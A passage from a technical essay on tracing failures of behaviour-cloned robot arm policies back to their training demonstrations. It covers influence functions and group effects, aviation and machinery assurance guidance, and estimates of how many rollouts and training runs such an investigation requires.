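The influence function can also score a demonstration outside the training set. Agia and colleagues estimate the effect of adding it as its influence divided by *n*, which is the formula for removing a demonstration with the sign reversed. For the constant policy, this predicts that adding the action −4 would lower *c* by 1.25, whereas retraining lowers it by 1. In this example, the formula overestimates the effect of addition and underestimates the effect of removal. An investigator could use it to score a new recording of a tilting part before retraining, but someone would first have to guess that tilting was the problem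 and record it.

### Redundant and conflicting demonstrations

Suppose ten recordings show the same careless grip on a part in the far corner of the tray. Deleting one changes little, because the other nine still teach the grip. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact size of this effect for linear regression. If a training set contains *m* identical copies of an example, each with leverage *h*, then

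$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } m}{\text{effect of deleting one}} = \frac{m(1-h)}{1-mh}.$$

If ten copies each have a leverage of 0.09, deleting all ten has 91 times the effect of deleting one. The sum of their influence scores would predict only a tenth of the true effect. The ratio has no upper limit, so a group can be decisive even if every member's score is close to zero.

Conflicting demonstrations cause a different problem, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation. Each recording seems harmful when considered alone, but the conflict between them causes the failures. In the earlier example of reaching from opposite sides, deleting either recording raised success from 50 to 80 per cent, but deleting both brought it back to 50.

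Demonstrations can also cause a failure together that none would cause alone. Suppose one group teaches the policy to grip a part near its edge, another teaches it to lift fast, and the part drops only when the policy does both. Deleting either group would stop the drops, so adding the effects of the two deletions would count the improvement twice. *ProxySPEX* (2025) uses the term "synergistic" for effects that several training items have together but none has alone.

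Hu and colleagues proved that choosing examples by their individual effects can miss the most influential group, even in linear regression and even if every individual effect is exact. They got better results in experiments by deleting one example, recalculating the effects and repeating. With the two conflicting recordings, an investigator would delete one, find that deleting the other would now do harm, and stop. But with two recordings of the same careless grip, the investigator would delete neither, because deleting either one alone changes nothing.

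### Small errors and causes outside the data

Small errors can grow until the robot reaches a state that no demonstration covers. Suppose each command makes the position error 5 per cent larger. An error of 0.02 millimetres would grow to 2.6 millimetres after 100 commands, enough to spoil a grip. All 150 demonstrations affect how closely the policy follows the path, so it makes little sense to trace such a tiny error to one of them. To check for this kind of failure, an investigator could start the arm from a recorded state just before the grasp. If it then grips well, the failure probably began earlier in the run.

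A worn gripper can produce misleading scores too. Suppose a worn finger pad drops parts at random, whatever the policy does. Changing the demonstrations would not affect the success rate, so exact performance influences would all be zero, but estimates from a limited number of rollouts would not be. If 25 rollouts of the one-parameter policy succeeded or failed by coin toss, the score of the demonstration marked 4 would typically be about 0.6 above or below zero, and that demonstration would rank last half the time. Replacing the pad and running the same policy again would reveal the cause without retraining.

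Sensors and surroundings matter in the same way. Cowling's policies started moving more often under brighter light, although their training data hadn't changed. In TuckBox, the scores correctly counted against sliding but contained no information about the bin's new weight. Sliding would have kept working if the bin's weight hadn't changed.

The training procedure can also affect success. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) retrained 72 policies for RoboMimic's Square task with the same demonstrations and seeds, but on a different machine with a different version of the code. The success rate fell by about 2 percentage points on average, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 0.2.

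The time limit made a much bigger difference in the same study. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations from two inexperienced operators succeeded 35 per cent of the time within the usual 25 seconds, and 52 per cent within 100 seconds. For two experienced operators, the longer limit raised success only from 55 to 57 per cent. The inexperienced operators worked slowly and their policies learned to do the same, so many of the recorded failures were runs that needed more time.

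### Redundancy or missing data?

Low scores for every demonstration can have two causes. Several demonstrations may have taught the robot the same fault, so deleting any one of them changes little, or the training set may lack the situation in which the robot fails, so no demonstration has much effect on the failure. An investigator can test the first explanation by deleting the suspected group and retraining, and the second by adding new demonstrations of the missing situation to the full set and retraining.

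| Deleting the suspected group | Adding the missing situation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer drops | No change | The group taught the fault |
| No change | Fewer drops | The training set lacked the situation |
| Fewer drops | Fewer drops | The group taught the fault, but new data can outweigh it |
| No change | No change | A different group, or a cause outside the demonstrations |

The first test needs a control that removes demonstrations at random. The second needs a comparison policy trained on the same number of extra ordinary demonstrations, because more data of any kind may help.

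Testing demonstrations in groups is much more practical than testing them one at a time if the group has a large effect. It takes about 150 rollouts of each policy to distinguish an 80 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one, compared with 4,200 for the two-point difference in the earlier example. Differences between training seeds would increase both numbers.

### Does a demonstration keep its worth in a mixed set?

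Adding up scores assumes that a demonstration is worth the same whatever else is in the training set. Guo and colleagues tested a version of this assumption by training policies on different mixtures of demonstrations. They used recordings of Square and Can from the two experienced and two inexperienced operators and trained 984 policies in the main experiment. For each mixture, they estimated how many demonstrations a policy needed to reach a given success rate.

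On Square, with the 25-second limit, a training set from the inexperienced operators had to be 1.55 times as large as one from the experienced operators, so each of its demonstrations was worth 1/1.55, or about 0.65, of an experienced operator's. If the demonstrations kept these values in a set drawn equally from both groups, they would be worth 0.82 on average, and the set would have to be 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as large as an experienced set. It actually had to be 1.37 times as large, about 13 per cent more than predicted (interval 6 to 21 per cent). On Can, the excess was 9 per cent (interval 1 to 17 per cent).

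Adding up separately measured values therefore gave a fair but optimistic estimate of the mixture's value. With a limit of 100 seconds, it could even rank the mixture in the wrong order. Policies trained on 100 mixed demonstrations of Square succeeded 47 per cent of the time, less than those trained on 100 from the inexperienced operators (52 per cent) or 100 from the experienced ones (57 per cent). A weighted average of the two groups' values could not have predicted this, because it always falls between them.

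The inexperienced operators' recordings were longer, so they supplied 66 per cent of the training examples in the mixed set. To check whether this explained the excess, the researchers trained policies with a sampler that drew every demonstration equally often. The excess was 14 per cent with this sampler and 15 per cent with the usual one, so unequal sampling was not the main cause. The difference in speed is a more likely cause, because operators who work at different speeds give the policy different actions to copy in the same situation.

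Even so, deleting the inexperienced operators' recordings would probably have made the policies worse. The researchers compared sets of 12, 16, 32 and 40 demonstrations from experienced operators with sets that also included an equal number from the inexperienced operators. The additions raised the success rate every time. Adding 40 to a set of 40 helped about as much as adding 18 more from experienced operators would have. An investigator who deleted these recordings would therefore reach a different conclusion from one who replaced them with recordings from experienced operators.

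Results also varied between pairs of operators. With 100 demonstrations, half from an experienced operator and half from an inexperienced one, two of the four pairs needed about 30 per cent more data than predicted, one needed about 5 per cent more, and one needed about 15 per cent less. Much of this spread seems to come from treating the operators in each group as equals. One inexperienced operator's demonstrations were worth a little over half as much as the other's. When the researchers used each operator's own value and allowed for a loss from combining two operators' demonstrations, most pairs' results were consistent with the prediction.

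The study measured the value of groups by retraining and did not test attribution scores. It covers only two simulated tasks and four operators, and its policies received exact object positions instead of images. In a smaller experiment with diffusion policies, the estimated excess was also positive, but the intervals included zero.

### Attributing a failure to a group

Research on group effects in machine learning largely began with Koh, Ang and colleagues' *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They built 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of its dataset. They filled many of the groups with similar examples so that removing a group would have a large effect. For each group, they added up the estimated influence of its examples and compared the total with the effect of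 retraining a logistic regression without the group. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, although the totals usually underestimated the size of the effect.

The sums also predicted the effect of deleting groups that arose naturally. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid online workers, the rank correlation between each worker's summed influence and the effect of deleting that worker's examples ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence, and workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others. A robot operator's recordings could similarly help with one task and harm another.

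These results may not extend to robot policies, because logistic regression has a single minimum and the derivation's assumptions hold. Koh and colleagues also constructed examples in which the summed influence had the wrong sign. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested groups of very similar examples in six combinations of dataset and model, including small neural networks. The rank correlation between summed influence and retraining ranged from strong to nearly zero. They improved it by up to 0.67 by adding a second term. If *δ* is the predicted change in the parameters after deleting the group, the new estimate is

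$$\nabla f^{\top}\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H_f\,\delta,$$

where *H_f* is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure *f*. The second term includes a contribution from every pair of examples, so it can detect that two of them push the measure in the same direction. It still relies on the usual estimate of *δ*, which can be much too small for a group of near-copies. For a robot, *f* would be the average return, and estimating its second derivatives from rollouts would probably take even more rollouts than estimating its gradient.

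Ignoring these interactions can make selection worse than choosing at random. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on 5 per cent of a large pool of examples. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence, 63.0 with random examples, and 66.9 when the selection accounted for interactions. But modelling interactions more accurately does not always improve selection. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* describes a test with 12 groups of data in which some sets of three groups were useful together. Its method was much better than two alternatives at finding those sets, but the best method for selecting data varied with the number of training results available.

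It is often better to trace a failure to a group of demonstrations than to a single one. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) argues that scoring individual items may be unnecessary when the aim is to prune a dataset or find mislabelled data, and that scoring groups takes less computation with similar accuracy. Robot demonstrations also come in groups, such as one operator's work or one day's session. If someone knocks a camera out of position one morning, every demonstration from that session has the same fault, and a test of the whole session is more likely to detect it than a test of any one demonstration.

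Groups still need to be chosen carefully, because an investigator who groups the lowest-scoring demonstrations will probably find that deleting them changes something, as in the Oregon study. Choosing the groups from the recording log before looking at any scores avoids this problem, but it doesn't separate causes that always occur together. If one operator recorded every demonstration on the day the camera moved, an investigator could not tell from deleting that day's recordings whether the operator or the camera was at fault.

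## What can attribution contribute to the assurance of a robot?

Attribution can suggest which demonstrations an investigator should test first, but the evidence has to come from the tests. Assurance means giving regulators, customers and co-workers good reason to believe that a machine is safe enough for its job. This includes explaining failures, and the usual way of explaining them no longer works when a robot has learned its behaviour from data.

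### Following a failure back to a requirement

Suppose engineers had programmed the arm by hand. One system requirement is that the arm must not drop a part, and a software requirement derived from it is that the grip force must stay above 20 newtons during the lift. One function controls the force, and one test checks that function. If the log of a failed run shows the force falling to 12 newtons, an investigator can go from the requirement to the function that implements it and find out why the test missed the fault.

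Engineers call this traceability, and they record the links in a matrix. *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (2026) used matrices for six automotive subsystems, with 83 system requirements, 128 software requirements, 124 components and 200 test specifications. Its links connect system requirements to software requirements, software requirements to components, and requirements and components to tests. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that aviation software standards require links in both directions between requirements and code, so that each line of code has a requirement that justifies it.

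Learning breaks this chain at the code. Engineers can still trace the program that runs a neural network, but the behaviour depends on the weights, and no requirement corresponds to a particular weight. Engineers also lose a standard check on their tests, which is to measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

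One response is to trace the data instead. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), tracing a learned parameter to a requirement means mapping the training data to requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes this process for an aviation network. The developers tagged each data file with the written data requirements it met, then used the tags to produce a traceability matrix and a chart of how well the files covered each requirement. For the arm, a tag might record that demonstration 37 was included to cover parts in the far corner of the tray.

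The tag records why demonstration 37 is in the training set, but not how the demonstration affected the policy. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) calls the relation between a dataset's characteristics and a system's compliance with its requirements "notoriously complex and difficult to establish". Attribution scores estimate part of that relation.

### What aviation asks of training data

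Aviation guidance sets out in detail what a developer should show about training data, though it doesn't apply to a factory arm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance, which means systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, and to show that the trained model meets its requirements and works on new inputs.

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, as guidance for companies seeking approval. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning from recorded data, so it is easy to see how the objectives would apply to the arm:

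| What EASA asks of a developer | How it relates to attribution |
|---|---|
| Check that the data cover the conditions in which the system will operate | Can reveal missing situations, which scores for existing demonstrations cannot |
| Trace each dataset to its source data, and show that every processing step is reproducible | Provides the records that an investigation needs |
| Provide evidence that training is reproducible | Makes it possible to compare retrained policies |
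| Analyse how changes in the training data affect learning | Scores could suggest which demonstrations to change |

None of these objectives requires a developer to estimate the influence of individual training items. The reproducibility objective comes close, because EASA lists the jackknife among the ways to estimate how much a model varies. The basic jackknife repeats a calculation with each item left out in turn, as leave-one-out retraining does, but here it is used to measure variation, not to find the item responsible for a failure.

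Attribution might be more useful for analysing changes in the training data. EASA's examples of such changes include replaced data points and labelling errors. Testing every possible replacement among 150 demonstrations would be impractical, so a developer could use influence scores to choose the replacements most likely to matter. EASA doesn't suggest this, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives. The developer would still have to persuade the regulator that the scores were accurate enough.

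Bezzecchi and colleagues say that documenting the whole pipeline, from raw data to the deployed model, lets engineers identify the root causes of anomalies. That is true of some causes. The records might show that someone processed batch four with the wrong camera calibration, but not whether that mistake made the robot arm drop parts.

EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it says respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that they cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, and that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems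 that may operate with nobody present. The consultation closed on 12 August.

The aviation industry's own standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart EUROCAE, is still a draft. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December 2026. According to the slides, the first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled data and do not change in service, and it excludes the two most safety-critical assurance levels. Behaviour cloning would be a permitted kind of learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

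### Rules for machinery and industrial robots

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, covers factory robots and, as adopted in 2023, was due to apply from January 2027. It requires the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy to keep them within a defined task and movement space. Where software performs a safety function, these machines must also be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It is debatable whether a policy that developers freeze before delivery counts as self-evolving. The records would help an investigator reconstruct what the robot did, but they wouldn't connect its actions to training demonstrations.

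The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in Part 1 and the application and robot cell in Part 2. Much of the protection comes from safety functions such as protective stops and speed limits, which engineers can build and verify separately from a learned policy. If a separate controller stops the arm whenever someone gets too close, the argument for that protection doesn't depend on what the policy learned from the 150 demonstrations. Attribution matters more for failures that these functions don't prevent, such as a dropped part.

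### Suggesting a cause, checking a repair and proving a cause

Of the uses of attribution, proposing a hypothesis requires the least evidence. If most demonstrations in batch four have bad attribution scores, an investigator has enough reason to test that batch first. A wrong guess wastes some training runs, but it can't make an unsafe arm look safe as long as someone tests the guess.

EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on those outputs unchecked. By this standard, attribution software that only suggests which demonstrations to test would need little approval, but it would need much more if a developer cited its scores as evidence of safety without retraining the policy to check them.

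To show that a repair worked, developers have to compare the repaired policy with the old one in new rollouts. Attribution scores add nothing to this evidence, because a fall in the share of dropped parts from 10 to 5 per cent would be just as real if the developers had picked the deleted recordings by length or by accident. The new rollouts should also start from new scenes. EASA warns that going back to correct the data after a test may invalidate the test set, because the set is no longer independent of the model's development.

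Proving that a group of demonstrations causes drops requires the same controls as a fair test of curation, with several training seeds for each dataset. If policies trained without the suspected group clearly dropped fewer parts than the control policies, this would show that the group makes drops more frequent, but not that it caused a particular drop.

### An investigation of the dropped parts

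Suppose the arm drops 10 per cent of its parts. The investigator first replaces the finger pads, checks the lighting and runs the same policy again, since some failures have no responsible demonstration. If the drops continue, the investigation could go as follows:

1. Save the policy, the demonstrations, the processing and training code, the random seeds, the software versions and the recordings of failed runs. For a VLA, save the pretrained checkpoint too, although scores for the fine-tuning demonstrations will not cover its pretraining data. Then retrain with nothing changed to check that the drops come back.
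2. Decide what counts as a drop, which checkpoint to test, how many rollouts to run and which starting scenes to use.
3. Score the demonstrations with the policy that failed and with several others trained independently on the same data. Rankings from different policies often disagree, so look for a batch that scores badly with most of them.
4. Remove the suspected batch and train new policies with several seeds.
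5. Train the same number of policies on all the data, and the same number after removing randomly chosen groups of equal size.
6. Run all these policies from the same new starting scenes, and record every kind of failure.

When the suspected group is a batch, removing other whole batches is a better control than removing scattered recordings. Recordings in a batch tend to share an operator, a day and lighting, so removing any batch could change the policy more than removing the same number of scattered recordings.

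The last step matters because deleting data can replace one failure with another. Suppose batch four contains most of the recordings of parts in the far corner, and one run in 20 starts with a part there. The results might look like this:

| Training data | Drops in all runs | Drops in the far corner |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 10% | 10% |
| Without batch four | 5% | 40% |
| Without another batch | 10% | 12% |

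The investigator was right that batch four made drops more frequent overall. But deleting the batch is a poor fix, because without it the arm drops four in ten of the parts it picks up from the far corner. Recording the far-corner demonstrations again with a better grip would probably work better.

### How many runs the investigation takes

If one policy drops parts at a rate of *p*₁ and another at *p*₂, the number of rollouts needed from each is roughly

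$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the formula gives 431 rollouts for each policy, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. At 30 seconds per rollout, each policy needs about 3.6 hours of arm time.

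This is enough to show that one particular policy is better than another, but not that removing batch four made the difference, because policies trained on the same data also differ. Suppose their drop rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between seeds. Distinguishing an average of 10 per cent from an average of 5 would take about 11 policies per training set, with 100 rollouts each. Even with unlimited rollouts, it would take seven per set. Training 11 policies on all the data, 11 without batch four and 11 without other batches would mean 33 training runs and 3,300 rollouts, which would take 27.5 hours of arm time.

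Rare failures are much harder to investigate. Distinguishing a drop rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent takes about 4,700 rollouts of each policy, before allowing for differences between seeds. An arm that drops one part in a thousand would also produce very few failed runs to score. Attribution is therefore easiest to check on frequent failures, which ordinary testing would find anyway, and hardest on the rare ones that remain when a robot is nearly ready for use.

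To show that a failure is rare, developers can count runs without one. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successful runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1 per cent and 3,000 runs, that chance is about 5 per cent, so 3,000 runs without a failure would support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. The claim applies only to that policy under the conditions tested, so if the developers delete a batch of demonstrations and retrain, they have to start counting again.

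### Attribution now, or more testing?

Agia's dissertation argues for using attribution as part of a wider effort to make robots reliable in use. Agia contends that showing what a policy can do is not enough, and develops mechanisms that operate around the policy. One is a runtime monitor that checks for inconsistent behaviour and lack of progress, without needing examples of failure. Another uses influence functions to trace successes and failures to demonstrations, which Agia presents as a means of "principled diagnosis". The monitor could flag runs that an investigator then tries to explain with influence functions.

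The TuckBox experiment is the best argument for this view, because the influence scores tended to count against the sliding demonstrations even though nothing in them looked wrong. Scoring also needs little or no extra time on the robot if developers have already run it to measure its failure rate. The 435 rollouts in the example are far more than the 25 CUPID used on a real robot.

Simpler checks than attribution may reveal more for the same effort, so there is a case for starting with them. In a coverage analysis, developers list the conditions that matter and count the demonstrations of each. EASA suggests dividing the operating domain into boxes, with one dimension for each condition. With five positions in the tray, four orientations of the part and three levels of light, the arm would have 60 boxes. If the 150 demonstrations fell into them at random, about five boxes would be empty,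 and developers could find those by counting, without rollouts or gradients. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) addresses the earlier step of designing the dataset to fit the operating conditions.

A coverage analysis could even have exposed the false association in Bookshelf before anyone ran the robot:

| Demonstrations | White background | Other background |
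|---|---|---|
| Book standing alone | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top | 20 | 40 |

The empty box shows that the policy never saw a book standing alone against another background, so it could learn to associate a white background with the horizontal pull. But this analysis works only if someone thinks to include background colour. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in images. In TuckBox, developers would have had to include the weight distribution inside the bin, which no camera could show. The main advantage of influence scores over coverage analysis is that nobody has to list the relevant conditions in advance.

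Time spent on the arm checking an attribution can't be spent testing the arm's performance. Checking whether batch four was responsible would take 3,300 rollouts, slightly more than the 3,000 successful runs that would show a drop rate below 0.1 per cent. Someone deciding whether to install the arm would probably learn more from the 3,000 runs. The committee drafting ARP6983 also puts performance first. Its slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

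For a single robot with a common fault, it therefore makes sense for developers to look for gaps in coverage, record the missing situations, retrain and test. Attribution becomes more useful when the coverage analysis finds no gap or new recordings don't help. Finding the cause may also be worth 33 training runs if the developers have used the same demonstrations to train other robots. If this arm learned a bad grip from batch four, the others may have learned it too, and repairing this arm's policy would leave theirs unchanged.
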